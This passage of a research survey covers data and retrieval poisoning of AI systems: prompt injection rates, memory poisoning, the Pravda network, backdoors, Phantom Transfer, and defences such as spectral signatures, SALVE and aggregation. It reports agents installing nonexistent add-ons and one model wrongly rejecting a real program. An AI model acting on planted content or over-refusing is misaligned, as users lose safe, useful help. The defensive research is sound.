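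Search results can also mislead a model when nobody has attacked it. In *SafeSearch* (2025), access to search changed an agent's answers to 46 of 1,000 health questions. In most of these cases, the agent became more willing to accept a risky treatment, often because it had found an unreliable source such as a personal blog.

### False statements and hidden instructions

A planted document can contain false claims or instructions to the model. Planting instructions is called prompt injection. A model can learn to ignore instructions it finds in documents, but it has to use their factual claims to be useful for research.

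Planted instructions seem to work less well now than they used to. In 2024, Zou and colleagues found that they succeeded 62% to 93% of the time, but the hidden instructions that Chen and colleagues tested almost never worked. The settings differ too much to measure the change, but comparisons within each newer test also suggest that instructions have become less effective. Jung and colleagues compared instructions with CorruptRAG, an attack introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that plants one misleading text per question. With one planted text each, instructions succeeded on average 33% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 18% on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 41% and 32% for CorruptRAG.

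False claims can also lead an agent to take harmful actions. In a small additional test, Chen and colleagues had agents recommend add-ons for an agent program, so a recommendation became a command to install something. Several fake sources praised add-ons that didn't exist, and GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted them in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, rejecting OpenClaw, a real agent program, in eight of ten cases with no planted content.

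### Poisoned memory

Some assistants keep notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. A planted document can add a false note, such as a preference the user never expressed. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, explains that the effect of an ordinary prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, while a false note can resurface weeks later. By then the user may have forgotten the document, and deleting it wouldn't remove the note.

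Memory poisoning works only if the assistant saves a false note, retrieves it later and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to plant invented facts about users. GPT-5.5 saved them up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. These figures cover only saving, so they overstate how often the attack changes an answer.

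But a saved note gets many chances. If it affects any one conversation with probability q, and conversations are independent, the chance that it affects at least one of the next n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 5%, that is 64% over 20 conversations.

Attack success depends on the design of an agent's memory as well as on the model. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that follows poison through many sessions, reports large differences in attack success between memory systems. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents that save and retrieve notes more readily do better on long tasks but are exposed to more poison, and existing defences against prompt injection protect them only partially.

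### The Pravda network

The best-known real case involves Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites that published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of running original stories, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people visit them, so some researchers suspect the articles are meant for AI systems, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

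In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false stories spread by the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the 15 stories in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%.

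*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a much lower rate. In April 2025, the researchers asked each of four chatbots 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

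The choice and wording of the questions probably explain much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard, wrote five about obscure claims in Pravda stories, and added three about well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked. They asked all 13 as neutral yes-or-no questions. In an earlier audit described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NewsGuard presented each claim to the chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as an open request for disinformation. NewsGuard probably used the same method in March, because the percentages fit a total of 450 answers, which matches 15 stories, ten chatbots and three wordings.

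If so, the 33% figure partly measures whether chatbots will write propaganda on request. The 5% figure is a better guide to what someone asking in good faith would get, but it comes from only 13 questions, and repeating them doesn't broaden the set.

The two teams also disagree about which answers to count. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim, and they accuse NewsGuard of mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. The breakdown above lists flagged claims separately. But NewsGuard's earlier audit had a category for answers that repeated a claim with a disclaimer, and it is unclear how the March audit counted these. NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't check how it counted them.

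Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links mainly to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The links appeared in answers to the obscure questions and some of NewsGuard's, where a search may find little except Pravda, but not in answers about the three well-known claims. The choice of product also mattered. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none.

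This is good evidence that gaps in coverage make the problem worse, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation, because a network that floods the web would also succeed first where it has the least competition from other sources. Lawfare likewise describes propaganda that exploits data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network aiming at such gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, while Pravda copies almost everything. This is a reasonable argument about intent, but copying so widely can still fill the gaps.

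There is little later evidence on chatbot answers. In November 2025, an author at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) repeated some of the questions and got no links to Pravda. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and pointed to fact-checkers. The author calls the test anecdotal.

### False stories on Reddit

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's search tool falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The Reddit group behind the report had started that January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews quotes a post that already contained the whole story, including the rabies and an absurd age for JD Vance, so the search tool may have copied the story rather than distorted it, leaving out the parts that gave away the joke.

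The answer appears to have been corrected since. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire. That rule is sensible for human readers, but a search tool that extracts one sentence from a post can lose the context that shows it is a joke. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that brands do much the same thing when they try to influence AI answers.

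### Telling a looked-up falsehood from a learned one

Dates sometimes show whether a model learned a falsehood in training or read it while answering. A model whose training ended before June 2026 can't have learned the rabies story in training, so it must have read it while answering. For older claims, a tester can ask the same model the same question many times with search and memory switched on and off. If the falsehood appears only with search on, the model probably found it through search. A link in the answer is weaker evidence because, as Alyukov and colleagues point out, chatbots often cite pages that contradict their answers.

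If the falsehood persists without search or memory, the model may have learned it or may be guessing. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes a test for memorised text. The lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without chat training, the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The test shows that the model had memorised the text, but a chatbot built on it might still reject the claim.

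The same test found no trace of another Russian operation's site, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda properly, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended. They may reach newer models, since the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* also found that Wikipedia editors had cited Pravda sites, which gives the network's claims another route into training data.

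DFRLab expects the archived pages to skew future models and cites the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, but in those experiments the documents planted a backdoor, which only a trigger activates. A political slant without a trigger probably depends more on Pravda's share of the text about a subject. That share could be high for obscure claims but would be tiny for the war as a whole.

The remedy depends on where the falsehood is stored. A search company can remove a planted page from its index or block the site, so that later answers no longer draw on it. It may have to do this repeatedly, because new Pravda sites replace blocked ones and other sites carry the same stories. For a poisoned memory, someone has to find and delete the false note.

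Deleting a web page does not change a model that has already learned from it. Fine-tuning can correct the false claims that a developer knows about, so DFRLab goes too far in saying that the only fix is to retrain the model from scratch. But to be sure that a model has learned nothing from a set of documents, a developer has to remove them from the training data, along with any copies and rewritten versions, and train again.

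## Detecting poison and protecting the data supply

Developers can guard against poison when they collect data, check the finished dataset, train the model, or test it afterwards. Checks at collection take little effort and can be very reliable, but each covers only one route into the data. Later checks cover more routes, but most of them look for unusual examples, so they can miss poison designed to look ordinary.

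### Hashes and their cost

Split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes an image after a dataset's makers have listed its address, has the most complete remedy. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each image, and the download program discards any file whose hash differs. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a different image with the same hash.

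The check also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of the CC-3M images with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

A perceptual hash would keep more images because it barely changes when someone resizes one. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the team doesn't consider this a real defence.

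Hashes also help only if people check them. Two of the older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes when the team began its work. The team looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes.

Carlini and colleagues suggest protecting against intruders who take over a maintainer's account by keeping a public log of every version of a dataset, similar to the logs that record website security certificates. Neither a maintainer nor an intruder could then quietly give different people different lists.

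### Random and delayed snapshots

Wikipedia could make well-timed edits harder by copying its articles in random order. A malicious edit would then reach the snapshot only if the article's turn came while the edit was still up. If editors take Δ hours on average to undo such an edit and the copying takes T hours, the chance of this is about

Δ / T

Carlini and colleagues put Δ at 2.5 hours for English Wikipedia. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would therefore keep out about 90% of malicious edits. Wikipedia could also copy an article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, which would also catch about 90% of malicious edits.

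Either way, about one malicious edit in ten gets through, no better than the 6.5% that the same team calculated for timed edits under the old system. That estimate was deliberately cautious, and a skilled attacker would probably have beaten it, but the comparison makes the benefit of these defences hard to judge. They would help least on quiet articles and in languages with few editors, where bad edits stay up longer. An attacker with many accounts could also keep restoring an edit.

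### Comments and records of origin

The open web has no trusted copy to check a page against and no editors who watch every page. Carlini and colleagues mention one partial substitute, which is to accept an image and its caption only if many websites carry the same pair. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also discard rare pairs.

Graf and colleagues suggest defending against planted comments by changing how programs extract text. A program that split comments from the main text could drop them or filter them separately. Dropping all comments would stop the attack the team studied, but it would also remove some useful discussion. It wouldn't work for forums, which consist mostly of comments.

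Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where people can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to see what visitors have added. Most new comments are innocent, so a comparison can only show a curator where to look more closely. Pages new to the archive have no earlier copy to compare. The researchers didn't test any of these ideas.

Website software may be a better place to intervene. WordPress runs about 85% of the sampled pages that have comment sections, and its default settings allow anonymous comments. Changing that default, or limiting how quickly one visitor can post, could protect a large share of those pages at once.

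A record of where each document came from, and when, lets a curator who finds one bad page remove everything else from the same source and work out which models have already trained on it. The record doesn't detect poison by itself.

### Word counts and model judges

A curator can search collected data for poison. One simple check is to compare how often each word appears in the dataset and in a clean reference, because a rare trigger will be far more common in the poisoned data. Another is to have a language model judge each example.

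The word check and the judge both work well against crude attacks. Draganov and colleagues tried them on a public backdoor dataset whose trigger was a made-up word, and each caught every example containing the word. On a dataset that used Israeli dishes to plant a hidden behaviour, the word check failed completely, while a judge given a full description of the attack caught all the poison. A judge without a description flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so a curator relying on it would discard a fair amount of good data.

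*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers tested three programs that look for unusual text, along with a model judge, on fine-tuning data that was about 2% poisoned. They set the three programs to flag 2% of the examples. Flagging examples at random would catch about 2% of the poison on average, but most of the set-ups caught none. The programs apparently rated the poison as at least as ordinary as the rest of the data.

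### Spectral signatures

Other methods examine how a trained network represents each example. Activation clustering, for instance, sorts the examples with a given label into groups by their internal features and looks for a suspiciously small one.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a related method for images. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". A network trained on this data comes to rely heavily on the mark, so the marked planes get features unlike those of real birds. For every image *x* with the label "bird", the method calculates

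score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(x) is the list of features for *x*, R̄ is the average list for that label, and *v* is the top singular direction, along which the features vary most around their average. The score is the squared length of the image's projection onto that direction.

For example, suppose a dataset has ten images labelled "bird", each with two features. Eight are real birds, four at (1, 0) and four at (−1, 0), and two are marked planes at (0, 5). The average is (0, 1). Subtracting it moves the birds to (1, −1) and (−1, −1) and the planes to (0, 4). The features vary most in the vertical direction, so *v* is (0, 1), and each bird scores 1 while each plane scores 16.

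The method fails if the planes stand out less. If they are at (0, 1), the features vary most in the horizontal direction and *v* is (1, 0). Each bird still scores 1, but each plane scores 0, so removing the highest-scoring examples would discard birds and keep all the poison.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. They removed the images with the highest scores and retrained the network from scratch. In most runs, ten or fewer poisoned images remained. Before the removal, the backdoor usually worked around 90% of the time or more. After retraining, its success rate was within two percentage points of a clean network's. The defender must guess how many poisoned images there are, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class, including classes with no poisoned images.

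The team also proved a condition under which the method is sure to work. If *e* is the poisoned share of a class and σ limits how widely the features of each group spread in any direction, the averages of the two groups must be at least

σ √(6/e)

apart. When 5% of a class is poisoned, that is 11σ, and at 0.1% it is 77σ. The method can succeed with less separation, but rare poison is clearly harder to find this way. That is a serious weakness against backdoors that need only a few hundred documents. Web text for pretraining also has no labels to divide it into classes.

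Correctly labelled poison is hard to find too. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures method on sets of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned in a way that kept their features close to those of clean images. The method flagged 135 images in each set. In most sets, none of these were poisoned, and in the best case it found about half of the poisoned images, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

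Researchers have since applied the method to models that work with program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives a reason: every attack it tested worked 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

### Eleven defences against Phantom Transfer

The Phantom Transfer attack passes on a fondness for a person, country or religion through short, dull answers that never mention that target. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences against it, including a baseline that removed a random tenth of the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on the data each defence left. "Informed" defences had help that no real defender would have, such as a full description of the attack or a clean version of the same dataset.

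| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Model judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
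| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE (a refinement of spectral signatures) | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest (an outlier detector) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison, informed | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of around ten points may be due to chance. No defence stopped the attack for all four targets. Even the classifier, which was unrealistically strong because it had learned from samples of the same four poisoned datasets, stopped only the pro-Stalin attack.

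Paraphrasing cut this model's rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% and more than halved it for Stalin and Catholicism, although the UK rate went up. Draganov and colleagues describe the effect as marginal, which seems too dismissive for this model. Paraphrasing helped less on the full GPT-4.1, where the Reagan rate fell only from 80% to 60%.

The word checks and judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. But the test was also very hard for filters, because every example in these datasets was poisoned. The attack's strength depends on the poisoned share, and removing a few per cent of a wholly poisoned dataset leaves that share at 100%. Spectral signatures and the other outlier methods assume that most of the data is clean, so they had no normal majority to compare the poison with. The results show that these checks can't make a dataset from a biased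 teacher safe. They are weaker evidence about cases where an attacker has mixed a small amount of the same material into clean data.

### Recovering the hidden instruction

A curator may do better by looking for what the examples in a dataset have in common than by judging them one at a time. SALVE, a method released in September 2026, does this by looking for an instruction that would explain the data.

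Suppose a model with a secret system prompt s* wrote an answer *y* to each request *x*. For any other system prompt *s*, the curator can calculate how well the same model predicts those answers. With enough data, the average loss is

average of −log p(y | x, s) = constant + D(s*, s)

The last term measures how far the model's predictions under *s* differ from those under s*. It is never negative and is zero when *s* is the secret prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* uses this to prove that no system prompt fits such a dataset better than the true one.

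There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 128 lists of numbers, which a program can adjust gradually to reduce the loss. These lists aren't text, but the model can often put them into words when asked to repeat its system prompt. SALVE builds a description one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data at each step.

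The researchers tested SALVE on number sequences from Qwen models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered description named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. LARGO, the earlier method that SALVE builds on, named it in 17, and seven other prompt-search methods never did. The average loss was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.437 with SALVE's descriptions and 0.410 with the true prompt, so the descriptions achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement.

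SALVE also found the animal in data that didn't change the student model trained on it. A curator could therefore detect a trait that one model doesn't learn but that another model, or the same model trained differently, might.

SALVE also works on preference data. The team ran it three times with each of five models on pairs chosen by logit-linear selection to encourage malice or sycophancy. A second model then predicted from each description how the data would change a model's behaviour. For almost every one of the five models, at least one description led the second model to the right trait, while randomly chosen pairs gave bland descriptions that didn't help it identify a trait. The descriptions aren't wholly reliable, as one that correctly suggested flattering people also contained a warning about carbs.

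These results are much more promising than those of the filters, particularly because curators can use SALVE without knowing in advance what to look for. But the team built all the datasets to carry a strong trait. A single description probably captures only a dataset's most prominent trait. A backdoor planted by 250 documents among billions would barely change the average loss, so SALVE would be unlikely to find it. An ordinary dataset may also have many slight leanings, and a curator would still have to decide which ones matter.

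### Training many models and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to limit the harm from poisoned data without detecting it. The method divides the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding an example doesn't change where the others go. Each poisoned example can therefore change only one model's vote.

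This gives a guarantee for each prediction. Ignoring ties, the result can't change if the number of examples added or removed is at most

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down. Suppose 50 models look at a picture, and 31 vote for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for other animals. The lead is 19 votes, so the prediction is safe against nine poisoned examples. Even if all nine turned a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, "cat" would still win by 22 to 21. An altered example counts twice, as one removal and one addition.

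The guarantee covers any kind of poison, however ordinary it looks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. Levine and Feizi also sort the data before training, so an attacker gains nothing by changing its order.

Accuracy falls because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed images that at least half of the test predictions can withstand.

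| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without poison | Images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

The method works well on digits because models can learn them from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, the network that Tran and colleagues trained on all of the data reached nearly 93% accuracy, so even with 50 models the guarantee lowers accuracy by more than 20 points. With 250 models the guarantee is weaker, because the models are so inaccurate that they often disagree.

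The accuracy loss is much smaller if the attacker can change only labels, because each model can then learn general features from all of the images without their labels. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for at least half of the test images withstood 392 false training labels. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the original method by giving each part of the data to several models, but this requires training several times as many models.

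With large language models, guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models even if they all agree. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens among them would leave each with about 12 billion, the amount that Souly and colleagues used for a model with 600 million parameters. Training all 500 models wouldn't necessarily take more computation than training one model on everything, but each would be far weaker, and every answer would require running all of them.

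The guarantee is also very pessimistic, because it assumes that a single poisoned document can change a model's vote. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor. If 250 were spread over 500 models, most models would get one or none.

Text causes a further problem, because a question can have many good answers and a long answer requires hundreds of votes in a row. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) therefore offers a weaker guarantee, which covers a particular harmful word or phrase but not harmless changes. Its method calculates how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make the models produce that output. In one setting, it could rule out the harmful output in more than 90% of cases over stretches of more than 20 tokens, against an attacker with nine poisoned examples. That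 may be useful for an agent that must never issue a certain command, but someone has to list the forbidden outputs in advance.

### Testing the finished model

A developer can also look for signs of poison in the trained model. Li and colleagues note that defences at this stage usually need access to the model's weights and a small set of clean data. Some are meant to detect whether a model has a backdoor, some to detect inputs that contain a trigger, and others to retrain the model so that it behaves normally.

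One common backdoor scan searches for a small change that pushes every input towards the same wrong answer. This method suits image classifiers, which have a short list of possible answers and pixels that a program can adjust gradually. Scanning a language model is much harder because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and the scanner must also recognise the bad behaviour when it appears.

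An audit tests a model's behaviour through conversation. Draganov and colleagues ran three kinds of audit on models poisoned with the pro-Reagan version of Phantom Transfer. The first used Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions the model being tested and another reviews the conversation. It scored the poisoned models about the same as a clean one. Asking direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, worked better. A judge flagged 100% of these tests on the poisoned model as suspicious, but also 30% of those on the clean one. Having the model finish a sentence about its loyalties gave mixed results.

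A false alarm rate of 30% is very high for a single test. If one model in 100 were poisoned, only about 3% of the models that failed the test would be poisoned. Repeating the test could separate poisoned models from clean ones, provided the clean models fail at random and not because of some harmless quirk.

Both direct questions and unfinished sentences were much worse at revealing the preference when it appeared only with a trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger mostly sees normal behavior. Draganov and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to a model's internals so they can, for example, compare its activity before and after fine-tuning.

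### Does the defender have the advantage?

Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the model trained on it. Anthropic uses this argument to justify publishing the result about 250 documents. It adds that attackers struggle more with getting anything into a company's data at all than with the number of documents they need.

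The history of Glaze and Nightshade supports the point that moving first is a disadvantage, since later tools could strip the protection from pictures already online. Likewise, a curator who keeps an old dataset can search it again whenever a better detector comes out, and the attacker can't change the poison already in that copy.

But moving second helps defenders much less if they don't know what to look for. In the Phantom Transfer tests, even a judge given the target and the method missed over 94% of the poisoned examples. Attackers can also study a public pipeline before they act. This didn't help much when Graf and colleagues used feedback from the filters to revise planted comments, but their attempt was fairly limited.

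Attackers and defenders also don't move in a fixed order. An attacker who posts comments can try again before every crawl, and one who has bought a lapsed domain can change an image at any time before the next download. In retrieval, the attacker can ask the assistant a question, see whether the planted page worked, and rewrite the page the same day.

A curator who finds the poison before training can remove it with almost no effort. If no one finds it until after release, the developer may have to retrain the model and can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's argument is therefore right for a developer who keeps the data, records its source, continues to search it and can afford to retrain, but many people who fine-tune a downloaded model on a downloaded dataset do none of this.

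### Official guidance

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published it in March 2025 to give people who write standards and security guides a common vocabulary, and it places no duties on developers. In June 2025, NIST said it had found an error in the report and would address it in a future revision.

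More practical advice came out on 22 May 2025, when the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI released a joint information sheet on AI data security. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read it. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

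The sheet covers accidents as well as attacks. Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm, lists the sheet's three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a system processes in use gradually stops resembling its training data. The agencies recommend controls for four phases of an AI system's life. The firm advises its clients to audit existing AI projects and update their incident response plans. The sheet is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

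### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data, which it calls data poisoning. It also covers tampering with pretrained components, which matters to companies that build on someone else's model. The article doesn't specify which methods are sufficient. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

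Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. This duty began in August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. In the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and, for scraped websites, the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

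The summary could help outsiders notice that a developer had scraped a large propaganda site or used a dataset later found to be poisoned. But it describes data only by dataset and domain, so it wouldn't reveal 250 planted comments scattered over 250 small blogs.
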